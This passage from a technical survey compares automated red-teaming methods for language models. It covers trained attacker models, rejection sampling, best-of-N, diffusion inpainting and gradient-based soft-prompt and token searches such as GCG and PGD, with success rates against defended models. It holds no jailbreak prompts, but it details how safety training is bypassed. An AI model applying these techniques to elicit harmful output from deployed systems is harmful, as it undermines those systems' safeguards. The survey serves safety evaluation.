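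The reference-model term is just as hard to balance. Two of the paper's example prompts have almost the same harm score, but one is shorter and much more likely under the reference model. The shorter prompt's total reward is more than 10²⁴ times the other's, so the ideal attacker would almost never generate the longer one.

A second stage makes this choice less important. Throughout the first stage, the training program saves every prompt that passes one threshold for harm and another for naturalness. The tester then fine-tunes the original reference model to imitate the saved prompts. A prompt that barely passed counts as much as one with a far higher reward, so this stage doesn't favor the highest-reward prompts.

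Against Gemma-2b-it, the attacker's success rate per prompt was 11.6% after the first stage and 85.2% after the second. The curiosity-driven attacker's success rate was 0%. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two-stage attacker succeeded on 81% of prompts, with an average cosine distance of 0.83 between them. In the runs against Llama 2, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second took two.

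The first stage did poorly on its own, so its main contribution was to collect good examples for the second. On Llama 2 it collected 9,021 prompts, while a curiosity-driven attacker used in its place collected none, which left the second stage nothing to imitate. This shows the choice of collector matters, but the team compared only those two. The second stage also can't recover a kind of attack the first never found.

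### Penalising what earlier rounds found

The investigator agents of Li and colleagues train in rounds, and each round penalises prompts that earlier attackers would have written. Given a string y that the target should produce, the attacker in round i earns

log p(y | x) − λ log m_{i−1}(x | y),

where m is a mixture of all the attackers so far. The usual penalty for leaving the reference model also applies. After the round, the new attacker π_i joins the mixture:

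m_i = (1 − η_i) m_{i−1} + η_i π_i.

Setting η_i = 1/i gives every attacker the same weight. To sample from that mixture, the tester picks one of the attackers at random and runs it.

In one experiment λ was 0.5, so a prompt that the mixture would write with probability e⁻²⁰ gets a bonus of 10, and one with probability e⁻⁸⁰ gets 40. The first, more familiar prompt is worth repeating only if it makes the desired string at least e³⁰ times as probable as the second does.

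The procedure follows the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method that improves an objective by solving a series of simpler linear problems. Here the objective includes the attacker's entropy, whose gradient at the current mixture m is −log m − 1. The next round adds the gradient without its constant, −log m, as a bonus.

The team first tested the method on ordinary web text, with four rounds. The first attacker's prompts were mostly instructions to repeat the desired string. Later attackers' prompts began with a table of relevant facts or consisted of a passage that the string would naturally continue. Entropy was 0.40 for the first attacker and 1.43 for the mixture. The mixture's average prompt scored worse than the first attacker's (a log-probability of −1.15 against −0.92), but its best prompt out of several scored better (−0.53 against −0.62), so variety helps here only if the tester can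 try several prompts.

On harmful requests, the first attacker achieved 98% of goals within 25 tries, which left little room for improvement, and the mixture also achieved 98%. When the aim was to make the target assert common misconceptions, the first attacker achieved 83.7% of goals within 25 tries and the mixture 85.2%. Pooling the prompts from three rounds raised the figure to 93%, but that allowed 75 tries per goal, and extra tries would have helped a single attacker too. Li and colleagues found only limited gains after the first few rounds.

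The penalty also works badly if the earlier attacker has collapsed to writing nearly the same sentence every time. Such an attacker assigns a very low probability to even a slight rewording, so the next attacker can avoid the penalty by rewording the sentence. In the jailbreak experiments, the team therefore based the penalty on an early checkpoint, which used much the same strategy with more variation.

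### Training the target between rounds

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, change the target instead of the reward formula. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train an attacker with the GFlowNet loss and save every prompt that the judge scores above a threshold.
2. After a fixed number of updates, have the target write refusals to the saved prompts, and fine-tune it on them.
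3. Reset the attacker to the reference model, empty its buffer, and train it against the altered target.
4. After about five rounds, fine-tune a fresh attacker on the successes from all of them.

A novelty bonus depends on an encoder to recognise that two prompts are alike. Fine-tuning the target to refuse attacks avoids this dependence, because any prompt the target now refuses earns little reward, however original the wording. Easy failures disappear first, so the attacker has to look for harder ones. The tester must be able to fine-tune the target, though, so black-box access isn't enough.

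Yun and colleagues compared Active Attacks with GFlowNet by taking 1,024 prompts from each method and fine-tuning a separate copy of the target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to refuse each set. They then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time, and GFlowNet prompts 0.07%. In the ICML 2026 abstract of *Active Attacks*, they describe this as a gain of more than 400 times.

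That ratio is imprecise because a rate of 0.07% over three runs of 1,024 prompts is about two successes, and one more or fewer would change the ratio by hundreds. The 31.28% rate also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. On Gemma 3 4B, the rates were 26.2% and 0.65%, a ratio of 40. Active Attacks still did much better on all four targets with the same number of judge queries. The extra fine-tuning took 78 minutes on top of 22.5 hours.

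### Which gains hold up

Each of these teams tested its own method with its own judge and code. In RedRFT, Zheng and colleagues reimplemented five reinforcement-learning attackers on the same PPO code to see how much the ideas themselves contribute to the results. They also corrected two faults in earlier evaluations, which had measured novelty against a growing set of prompts and counted gibberish prompts.

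None of the five attackers scored above 0.5 on a combined measure of toxicity and variety. The ranking is more useful than the scores, which are hard to interpret on their own because the variety part is the logarithm of a density and has no obvious maximum. DiveR-CT resembles the curiosity-driven attacker, except that it treats gibberish as a constraint, and it ranked higher. The weight on its gibberish penalty rises while the attacker exceeds a set gibberish limit and falls otherwise, so the tester doesn't have to fix the weight in advance.

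Zheng and colleagues then trained an attacker with their own variety score as a reward, and it beat the older methods by a wide margin. This is unsurprising, because the attacker was trained on half of the measure used to evaluate it. All the experiments used GPT-2 as both attacker and target, with prompts of at most ten tokens, so the results may not hold for larger models.

In larger tests, the curiosity bonus also increased variety of wording, but its success rate varied widely between runs. Beutel and colleagues measured a success rate of 69%, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across three runs. The mean and spread that Yun and colleagues report on Gemma 3 4B are consistent with two runs in which nearly every prompt worked and one in which almost none did. Beutel and colleagues also found the curiosity-driven prompts "fairly uniform to the human eye", despite their better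 diversity scores.

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) investigated this mismatch in *RedTopic* by measuring topic variety separately. They embedded each prompt and its reply using Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, and averaged the cosine distance to the nearest neighbours. Sets of prompts with one template and many topics scored between 0.11 and 0.15, while sets with many templates and one topic scored between 0.03 and 0.05. An ordinary sentence encoder scored the single-topic sets higher on average. But two other safety classifiers barely separated the two kinds of set, so the measure depends heavily on the choice of Llama Guard.

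They then compared attackers against GPT-4o, computing the distances only over successful prompts:

| Attacker | Success, per prompt | Sentence distance | Topic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.7% | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| Curiosity-driven | 82.4% | 0.45 | 0.010 |
| DiveR-CT | 79.9% | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| DiveR-CT with a topic reward | 48.1% | not given | 0.048 |
| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.52 | 0.139 |

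On GPT-4o, the curiosity bonus increased sentence distance but halved topic distance. The curiosity-driven attacker had a greater sentence distance than ordinary reinforcement learning on all seven targets, but a smaller topic distance on five. On GPT-4o, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly produced stories about hackers. CALM, another novelty-seeking attacker, mostly produced stories about assassins, in more varied language.

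The comparison is somewhat unfair to attackers that succeed often, because having more successful prompts in the sample tends to bring each one's nearest neighbours closer, which lowers the distance. This effect may explain some of the smaller gaps, but it is unlikely to explain one as large as that between 0.010 and 0.139.

RedTopic gets much of its prompt variety from outside the attacker model, as Beutel's method does. Its attacker starts each prompt from an everyday Reddit snippet and earns a reward if the target's reply stays close to that snippet. Without this reward, the attack success rate rose to 61.8% and topic distance fell to 0.028. The paper's new version of PPO, which handles several rewards at once, made training more stable but hardly changed the average result.

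Whether RedTopic is better depends on how much success a tester will give up for variety. Ding and colleagues multiply success by variety and get 3.23 for RedTopic, compared with 1.35 for DiveR-CT and 2.31 for DiveR-CT with a topic reward. The product is a sum of distances, although they describe it as the number of distinct topic-level vulnerabilities found in 100 attempts. One success at a distance of 1 contributes as much as 100 successes at a distance of 0.01.

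### Distinct topics and distinct failures

Yun and colleagues measure topic more simply, using Llama Guard 2 to assign each prompt to one of 11 hazard categories. Their categorical distance is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall in different categories. It is 0.83 if the prompts are spread evenly over six categories, and no more than about 0.1 if 95% are in one. The GFlowNet attacker had a fairly high cosine distance, but their example prompts from it are all about finding out where somebody lives. The examples from Active Attacks cover six categories.

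Some of those extra categories may come from the judge's mistakes. One of the six examples is an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the target answers normally, but Llama Guard classifies it as specialised advice. Llama Guard provides both the reward and the categories, so an attacker that no longer finds easy failures may shift to subjects where the judge is too strict.

Even a correct count of topics can differ from the number of failures, because one repair may stop a template that works on many topics, while two unrelated tricks on the same topic may need separate repairs. The cross-attack experiment provides a more direct test by measuring whether repairing one set of failures also removes another. The table gives success rates per prompt, averaged over four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each row is a target fine-tuned to refuse one attacker's prompts,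 and each column is an attacker.

| Target trained to refuse prompts from | REINFORCE | Curiosity-driven | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| REINFORCE | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Curiosity-driven | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

REINFORCE does not reward novelty, and its example prompts are almost identical. But training one target to refuse REINFORCE's prompts reduced the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate from 82% to 17%, and doing the same with Mistral 7B reduced it from almost 100% to zero. The retrained Mistral still failed on 39% of the GFlowNet prompts and 72% of those from Active Attacks, so it had not learned to refuse everything. On Mistral, the curiosity-driven attacker therefore seems to have found new wordings for a failure that REINFORCE, the simplest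 method, had already found.

GFlowNet prompts covered more, and the prompts from Active Attacks covered nearly everything that the other attackers found. But the test favors Active Attacks, because its attackers trained against targets repaired in the same way, by fine-tuning on refusals. The methods might rank differently for a developer who used an input filter instead.

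## Comparison with rejection sampling

Mode collapse comes from training, so a tester can avoid it by leaving the generator alone. Rejection sampling does this in four steps:

1. Draw a prompt from an unchanged generator.
2. Send it to the target.
3. Have the judge score the response.
4. Keep the prompt if the judge flags a failure, otherwise discard it, and start again.

### Exact samples of the failures

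Write π_ref(x) for the generator's distribution and f(x) for the probability that the judge flags the target's response to x. The probability that a single draw produces x and passes the filter is π_ref(x)f(x). Adding this up over all prompts gives the overall success rate, p. The kept prompts therefore follow the distribution

π_ref(x)f(x) / p,

which is the population of failures for that generator. A trained attacker with a KL penalty at best approximates a distribution like this, whereas every kept prompt is an exact draw from it.

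The guarantee covers only failures as the judge defines them, so the judge's false alarms stay in the sample too. The kept prompts are also limited to what the generator produces. Perez and colleagues found that their zero-shot questions were mostly about work, school, family, romance and hobbies, and filtering can't add topics that were never generated. Their procedure also changed the distribution slightly. They sampled each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens that held 95% of the probability, which rules out some unusual prompts, and they removed duplicates, which makes common prompts count for less.

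If each query succeeds independently with probability p, rejection sampling needs 1/p queries per success on average, or about 27 at the 3.7% success rate of the zero-shot questions. The probability of at least one success in N queries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which at that rate is about 85% for 50 queries and 95% for 80.

### New prompts or new responses

A tester can repeat an attack by drawing new prompts or by drawing new responses to the same prompt. If each response to a prompt x is a failure with probability f(x), the chance of at least one failure in N responses is 1 − (1 − f(x))^N, which stays at zero if the target never fails on x. Suppose 3.7% of the generator's prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do. Fifty responses to one randomly chosen prompt then include a failure only 3.7% of the time, compared with 85% for one response to each of fifty prompts. If every prompt instead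 causes a failure 3.7% of the time, both methods reach 85%. On average, N new prompts are at least as likely to produce a failure as N responses to one prompt, because (1 − f)^N is convex in f.

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of repetition on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Its method, LIAR, uses the smallest GPT-2 model to add up to 30 tokens to a harmful request, generating a new continuation for each try. The table gives the share of 104 requests that succeeded at least once.

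| Prompts sent | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request every time | 2.8% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| The request with a new continuation each time | 12.6% | 53.1% | 97.1% |

Repeating the request soon stopped helping, while new continuations kept producing failures. Part of the gap arises because the continuations work better even on a single try. The judge was also crude, matching keywords in roughly the first 30 tokens of the reply, and a continuation can change what is being requested. One example that the paper counts as a success only finishes the prompt's last sentence.

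Sampling repeated responses to a prompt is useful when the tester cares about that particular prompt, for instance because thousands of users will send it. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B without any attack, at temperature 1. On a single try, 12% succeeded. If every request had a 12% chance on each try, 72% would succeed within 10 tries and nearly all within 100. Only 31% succeeded within 10 tries, 56% within 100 and 71% within 1,000, because the successes were concentrated on the easier requests.

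### How much of an optimiser's gain is extra sampling

Many attacks optimise a prompt step by step and also get more tries along the way, so a rising success rate may come from either. Beyer and colleagues separated the two effects for five attacks on four open models. They saved the prompt from every step, drew many responses to each, and compared each prompt with the first one at the same number of tries. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved the prompt. AutoDAN evolves handwritten templates, which already worked so well on two of the models that optimisation could add little.

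GCG's improvement was also narrower than its success rate suggests. Models refused its optimised prompts less often, but when they complied, most were about as likely to give a harmful reply as before.

Against Llama 3.1 8B, one optimisation step took as much computation as sampling 35 responses for PAIR, 92 for GCG and 392 for a GCG variant that learns from a judge's scores. The original attacks mostly sampled a single response at the end. Spending some of the same computation on more responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, and in some cases sampling more matched the original results with a hundredth of the computation. The advantage would be smaller for a tester limited by queries rather than computation.

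More samples also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Two people checked 400 flagged responses. They agreed with the judge on 59% of those from the single-response attacks, and on 54% of those that were the only flagged response among many to the same goal. Beyer and colleagues conclude that sampling keeps its advantage, because most successful goals had several flagged responses. But their correction for judge errors assumes that the errors on one goal are independent, and a judge that misclassifies a certain style of reply could be wrong about all the flagged responses to a goal.

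Beetham and colleagues ran a similar test on PAIR with 90 tries per goal. PAIR achieved 98.8% of the goals with 30 conversations of three rounds each, and 92.7% with 90 separate first attempts. The success rates per prompt were 7.2% and 6.5%, respectively. Feedback from the target therefore helped a little, but most of PAIR's success came from trying 90 times.

None of these attacks involves training a language model by reinforcement learning. The rise from 3.7% to 42.3% in Perez and colleagues' experiment can't come from extra tries at test time, because both figures are rates per question. But the attacker used many queries during training, and rejection sampling could have used those queries to find failures.

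### When training pays for itself

Suppose training takes T queries and raises the success rate from p₀ to p₁. Finding n failures then takes n/p₀ queries with rejection sampling and T + n/p₁ with the trained attacker. The two costs are equal at

n = T / (1/p₀ − 1/p₁).

With p₀ = 3.7% and p₁ = 42.3%, each failure takes 27.0 queries before training and 2.4 after, a saving of 24.7. If T is 36,864, the queries saved equal those used in training after about 1,500 failures. This result illustrates the formula and is not a measurement, because the two rates are from Perez and colleagues, while T is the number of training prompts in each of Tava's runs, which used a different attacker and target.

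The starting rate matters much more here than the final one. Even an attacker that always succeeded would have to find about 1,400 failures to make up for the same training. The next table keeps T at 36,864 and changes the rates. The first row uses the rates that Padmakumar and colleagues measured on their training goals, and the last row is hypothetical.

| Rate before training | Rate after training | Queries saved per failure | Failures needed to break even |
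|---|---|---|---|
| 33.9% | 85% | 1.8 | 20,800 |
| 3.7% | 42.3% | 24.7 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 997.5 | 37 |

When the target model fails often, rejection sampling is usually the better choice. Padmakumar and colleagues' untrained model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on a third of its attempts, and its successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. Training helped even less on goals outside the training set, where it raised the average success rate from 20.9% to 29.4%. That reduces the queries needed per successful attack by 1.4.

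Reinforcement learning has the advantage when failures are uncommon but still frequent enough to provide a training signal. With an initial success rate of 0.1%, an attacker would produce about 37 successes in 36,864 training prompts even if it never improved. Those may not be enough to raise its success rate to 40%, because GRPO learns little from groups without a success.

Neither method is likely to find very rare failures. If one prompt in a million triggers the failure, 36,864 draws have only a 3.6% chance of including such a prompt. The tester then needs a better generator, a warm start or a graded reward.

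*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that both handwritten injections and an automated search failed against browser agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The search made 50 attempts on each model, with five queries for each pair of task and template. The paper calls it a reinforcement-learning baseline, but it tried random tokens and reused the best ending found so far, without training an attacker. Fifty independent failures would also be compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%. The experiment shows that a small search can fail, but not whether a trained attacker would have done better.

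The break-even formula makes two simplifications that shift the break-even point in opposite directions. The first is that it counts every success equally, although a collapsed attacker mostly repeats itself. If only one in ten of the trained attacker's successes were new, its useful success rate would be 4.2%, and the break-even point would rise from 1,500 to about 10,900 new failures. If only one in twelve were new, training would never break even.

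The formula also ignores failures found during training. If 10% of the 36,864 training prompts succeeded, the log would contain about 3,700 failures, while rejection sampling would have found about 1,400 with the same number of queries. The attacker would then have overtaken rejection sampling before training ended. However, the attacker kept changing during training, so the logged prompts aren't a sample from any one distribution.

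### Best-of-N and what its guarantee covers

Best-of-N sampling draws N prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. With a yes-or-no score, this is rejection sampling with a fixed budget. With a graded score, it also returns the most promising prompt when none succeeds.

Beetham and colleagues prove a bound on how far LIAR, their best-of-N attack, falls short of an ideal attacker, π\*, that always writes the highest-scoring prompts. Let F(x) be the share of the generator's prompts that score below x, so that a prompt at the 99th percentile has F = 0.99. The bound is

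E_π\*[log F(x)] − E_best-of-N[log F(x)] ≤ KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) / (N − 1).

If π\* always writes one prompt that the generator would write once in a billion tries, the KL divergence is 20.7. With N = 100, the gap is at most 20.7 / 99, or 0.21, and shrinks toward zero as N grows. The paper concludes that LIAR provably approaches an optimal attack.

But the bound applies to a prompt's rank, not to its score or its chance of success. If no two prompts tie, the average of log F for the best of N is exactly −1/N, so the best of 100 prompts typically lies around the generator's 99th percentile. If only one prompt in 10,000 works, a prompt at the 99th percentile still fails, and best-of-100 succeeds about 1% of the time. Best-of-N also can't make any prompt more than N times as likely as it is under the generator. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so it can reach rarer prompts but can also collapse.

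The generator's variety matters more as N grows. When Beetham and colleagues tested several generators against Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded on 32.9% of requests with one try, compared with 12.6% for GPT-2. Within 100 tries, Llama reached only 41.4%, while GPT-2 reached 97.1%. Lowering GPT-2's temperature from 1 to 0.1 similarly raised its single-try rate from 12.2% to 18.6% but lowered its 100-try rate from 95.2% to 84.6%. A tester who uses single-try success to choose a generator, or to decide when to stop training an attacker, could end up with one that is worse at finding failures across many goals.

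### Fine-tuning on the successes

The prompts that pass the filter can also be used as training data, and Perez and colleagues trained their supervised model this way. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 3.7% to 8.7%, while the share of three-word sequences that were unique fell from 70.5% to 61.6%. That share was 23.3% for their most successful reinforcement-learning attacker.

This method needs no queries beyond those that rejection sampling has already made, and it makes reinforcement learning harder to justify. With a starting rate of 8.7% instead of 3.7%, the break-even point in the earlier calculation rises from 1,500 failures to about 4,000.

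The first update in fine-tuning on successful prompts is the same as a score-function update in reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no baseline. Both raise the log-probability of each successful prompt and ignore the others. The methods differ after that because reinforcement learning draws new prompts from the updated attacker, while fine-tuning continues with the old ones.

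Repeating the cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning brings them closer again. If each round copied its kept prompts perfectly, the generator's distribution after k rounds would be proportional to

π_ref(x) × f(x)^k.

If two prompts were equally common at first, and one worked 90% of the time and the other 80%, the first would be 1.125 times as common as the second after one round and about 3.2 times as common after ten. The distribution after k rounds is also optimal for reinforcement learning with log f(x) as the reward, where f(x) is the success rate of prompt x, and a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1/k. More rounds therefore have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty.

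Finite sampling further narrows the range of attacks, as it does in reinforcement learning, because the prompts kept in a round may not include a rare trick. Fine-tuning the original model on the pooled successes from all rounds reduces this risk, as in the last stage of GFlowNet training.

A generator can also learn from successes that another search method finds. Beetham and colleagues describe two examples. AmpleGCG learns from successful suffixes that GCG found. AdvPrompter alternates between searching for a good suffix for each request and fine-tuning a language model to write those suffixes, until the process converges.

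AdvPrompter's training took 22 hours, while LIAR was ready in 37 seconds. Across six models, AdvPrompter succeeded on an average of 46.0% of requests with one try and 87.0% within 100, compared with 32.7% and 79.5% for LIAR. The difference was much larger on Llama 2, the hardest of the six, where AdvPrompter reached 28.9% within 100 tries, while LIAR reached 3.9% within 100 and only 9.3% within 1,000. Although AdvPrompter doesn't use reinforcement learning, the pattern fits the break-even calculation, since training helped most where untrained prompts rarely worked.

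### Sampling prompts from a desired answer

A better generator can raise the success rate without any training against the target. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily answer a prompt but has no direct way to write a prompt that would lead to a given answer. A diffusion language model can do this, because it starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order.

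*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses this ability in an attack called Inpainting. The tester places a harmful answer, y\*, after 64 blank tokens. The model fills in the blanks over 64 steps, and the program restores y\* at every step in case the model has changed it. This produces an approximate sample from p(x | y\*), the diffusion model's distribution over prompts that come before that answer. The tester then sends the sampled prompts to the target and filters them as usual.

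The method is meant to achieve a higher success rate per prompt than an ordinary generator. It works to the extent that the diffusion model has learned a relationship between prompts and answers similar to the target's.

The table compares Inpainting with a best-of-N attack that makes random changes to the request. The experiments used 100 harmful goals, and each attack had 2,000 tries per goal. The last three targets are versions of Llama 3 8B with extra training to resist attacks.

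| Target | Inpainting | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% |
| With Circuit Breakers | 100% | 77% |
| With latent adversarial training | 98% | 6% |
| With MixAT | 88% | 2% |

Both methods had the same number of tries and the same judge, so extra sampling can't explain the difference. The absolute rates are less reliable, because a single false positive in 2,000 tries is enough to count a goal as achieved, and the judge was a version of StrongREJECT, which produced many false positives in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Inpainting also beat random changes on GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, with a success rate of 53% within 100 tries compared with 13%.

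The paper describes Inpainting as orders of magnitude more efficient than its competitors, but the comparison counts only the computation needed to write the prompts. It excludes the tester's queries to each target, which can reach 200,000 (2,000 tries for each of 100 goals).

The researchers also tried using the target to guide the sampling. At each of 100 steps, the diffusion model proposed eight versions of the prompt, and the program kept the one that made y\* most probable under the target. Each finished prompt therefore needed 800 evaluations by the target. The guided prompts did no better than the same number of extra unguided samples.

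The choice of diffusion model made more difference. Models with more pretraining succeeded more often against the defended targets, while those fine-tuned to follow instructions did poorly. In later work cited in the paper, training the diffusion model to prefer prompts that elicit harmful answers raised success rates further, so inpainting can also be a starting point for training.

### Comparisons at equal query budgets

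A direct comparison would give rejection sampling as many queries as the reinforcement-learning attacker uses in training and testing together. Both methods would start from the same generator and use the same judge, and the researchers would count distinct failures. None of the studies described here makes this comparison. Padmakumar and colleagues use the same base model for both methods, but their success rates leave out the training queries.

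Using the same number of queries, OpenAI compared N independent attempts by an untrained attacker with N sequential attempts, in which the attacker could read the target's replies and revise its attack. The sequential attempts got the target to break its instructions in more of the test cases, and the gap widened as N grew. Sequential attempts are therefore a stronger untrained baseline than independent sampling, at least for an attacker that can use feedback.

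OpenAI also compared GPT-Red, its trained attacker, with GPT-5.5 on prompt-injection scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded more often with the same number of calls to the target, so training made each call more productive. But the comparison doesn't count the computation used for training, which was as much as in some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. It therefore doesn't show that training reduced the total computation needed to find a given number of failures.

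A tester can largely determine whether training an attacker is worthwhile for a particular target by sampling first. If the success rate is 3.7%, a thousand samples would estimate it to within about 1.2 percentage points and produce about 37 adversarial prompts. If training then looks worthwhile, the tester can use those prompts to warm-start the attacker.

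## Comparison with soft prompts projected into text

Rejection sampling discards a prompt that almost works along with one that has no chance, and reinforcement learning often gives both the same reward. A tester with white-box access can tell them apart and use the target's gradients to find changes to the input that make a chosen answer more probable, even while the target would still refuse. Gradients only apply to continuous numbers, but text consists of separate tokens, so the tester has to optimise something continuous and turn it into text during the optimisation or at the end.

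### Optimising a soft prompt

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses soft prompts to look for abilities that ordinary prompting might miss. To look for a failure, the tester picks an answer, y\*, and then follows these steps:

1. Insert a few vectors, e, next to the vectors of the request's own tokens. They can start as random numbers or as copies of real tokens' vectors.
2. Run the target and compute the loss, ℓ(e) = −log p(y\* | request, e).
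3. Pass the gradient of the loss back through the target to the inserted vectors, leaving the target's weights unchanged.
4. Move the vectors a small step against the gradient, e ← e − η∇ℓ(e), where η is the step size, and return to step 2.

Like Du and colleagues' reward, this loss measures progress even when every reply is a refusal. Its gradient is also far more detailed than a single reward. With 20 soft tokens of 4,096 numbers each, one backward pass gives 81,920 derivatives, whereas a query to a black-box target usually gives one score.

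Soft prompts can be very effective. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), 20 soft tokens made two small models answer in German for 97% and 93% of 30 prompts, better than a search over real tokens did. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a single soft token to keep an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from finishing. They trained the token to make words such as "wait" more likely after each step of reasoning. The model then ran to its 4,000-token limit on all of 50 school mathematics problems, compared with 2% of them without the soft token.

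### The projection gap

When Zhang and colleagues replaced their soft token with the nearest real one, the loss typically returned to its level before training. The nearest token was farther away than the soft token could move without losing its effect. Adding random noise during training and projecting repeatedly didn't fully close the gap.

For example, suppose there are three tokens with two-dimensional vectors, and the loss at the point (a, b) is 0.1a² + 10b². The best soft token is then at (0, 0), between the real tokens.

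| | Position | Distance from the soft token | Loss | Probability of y\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft token | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Token A | (0, 1) | 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Token B | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.9 | 41% |
| Token C | (−2, −2) | 2.8 | 40.4 | almost 0 |

Projection picks A, and with A the target almost never gives the answer. The tester might conclude that no token works, although B would succeed 41% of the time. Distance predicts success poorly here because the loss rises 100 times as steeply in the vertical direction as in the horizontal one. Real models' vectors have thousands of dimensions, and a short move in any of the steep ones can make the prompt fail.

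### Projecting at every step

Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, project throughout the search. Their algorithm, PEZ, keeps a soft prompt but computes the gradient at its projection, e′:

e′ = nearest tokens to e

e ← e − η∇ℓ(e′).

In the example, ordinary optimisation stops at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero. PEZ instead uses the gradient at A. That gradient is (0, 20), so it keeps pushing the soft token away from A. With a step size of 0.05, the soft token moves down to (0, −2), where C is nearest, and C's gradient moves it back up. Each round also shifts it slightly to the right, and after about 140 steps B becomes the nearest token. The soft token then drifts away again, so the program needs to store the best token it has tried.

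PEZ recovered a little over half of a soft prompt's benefit in an early test on sentiment classification. GPT-2 Large (2019) was right 80.8% of the time without a learned prompt, 88.1% with one from PEZ and 93.4% with a soft prompt. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) found that PEZ underperformed for jailbreaks, which the earlier test didn't cover.

### Optimising token probabilities

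The search can also adjust how probable each token is at each position. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced an attack of this kind called GBDA. It learns a table of scores, Θ, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities. The target receives a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, with weights

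w_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T),

where i is the position, j the token and g random noise. This is the Gumbel-softmax distribution. At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight falls on one randomly chosen token, so the target sees something close to ordinary text, but the weights still change smoothly with Θ and the gradient exists. After training, the tester draws real tokens from the learned probabilities and checks whether they work.

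Using weighted averages does not by itself remove the projection gap. In the two-dimensional example, weights of 6/11 for A, 2/11 for B and 3/11 for C produce (0, 0), where the loss is zero. But A is the most probable token, and choosing it gives the same failed prompt as before.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) addresses this by limiting how mixed the weights can be. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024), each step first moves the weights against the gradient, which can leave some negative or make them no longer add up to 1. The program then moves them to the nearest valid set of weights, a point on the simplex, by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting any negative results to zero. This removes many tokens entirely. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0 after subtracting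 0.1.

PGD also limits the quantity 1 − Σ_j w_j², which is zero when one token has all the weight. It is 0.48 for the weights 0.6 and 0.4, and about 0.60 for the misleading mixture of A, B and C. If the quantity exceeds the current limit, PGD moves the weights away from an even mixture. It then takes the token with the most weight at each position, tests the resulting text, and keeps the best text so far. In one run, the two projections cut the possible tokens per position from about 65,000 to about 10.

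### Searching among real tokens

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses only real tokens throughout its search. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for the current tokens, tests hundreds of prompts that each change one token, and keeps the best. The gradient only approximates the effect of a swap, because it describes a tiny change and a swap is a large one. Testing the candidates corrects for this, so GCG has no projection gap, but it has to run the target many more times.

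Geisler and colleagues gave each of the three methods a minute per request on Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model. PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. GCG took only about 18 steps in that minute and PGD about 1,700, so each GCG step achieved far more. These figures are from 2024, and the team judged success by matching stock phrases. They had also tuned PGD and GBDA on this model. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, so its minute per request is the total time divided by 25.

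A working token sequence can still fail when the tester sends it as text, because the target may split the text differently. In the GBDA paper's example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokenizer then splits into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed in this way, with little effect on the attack's success.

### Reading the projected text as an explanation

If a soft prompt projects to a sensible sentence, the sentence might seem to explain why the target failed. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading this can be. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks while also pulling them towards an unrelated text. The loss was

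ℓ(e) + γ × (squared distance from the unrelated text's vectors) / (number of tokens).

With γ = 0.01, the projection had an overlap of at least 94% with the unrelated text on four of the tasks, and accuracy was at most 2% below that of an unrestricted soft prompt. On the remaining task, the overlap was 86% and the loss of accuracy 2.3%. One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy, although its projection was an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Soft prompts that projected to a correct description of the task lost about as much accuracy as those that projected to irrelevant text.

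Each token has a region of vectors, called its Voronoi cell, that are closer to it than to any other token. All the vectors in a cell project to the same token, but the model can respond to them very differently. These responses can vary more in larger models. On the sentiment task, accuracy fell by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest.

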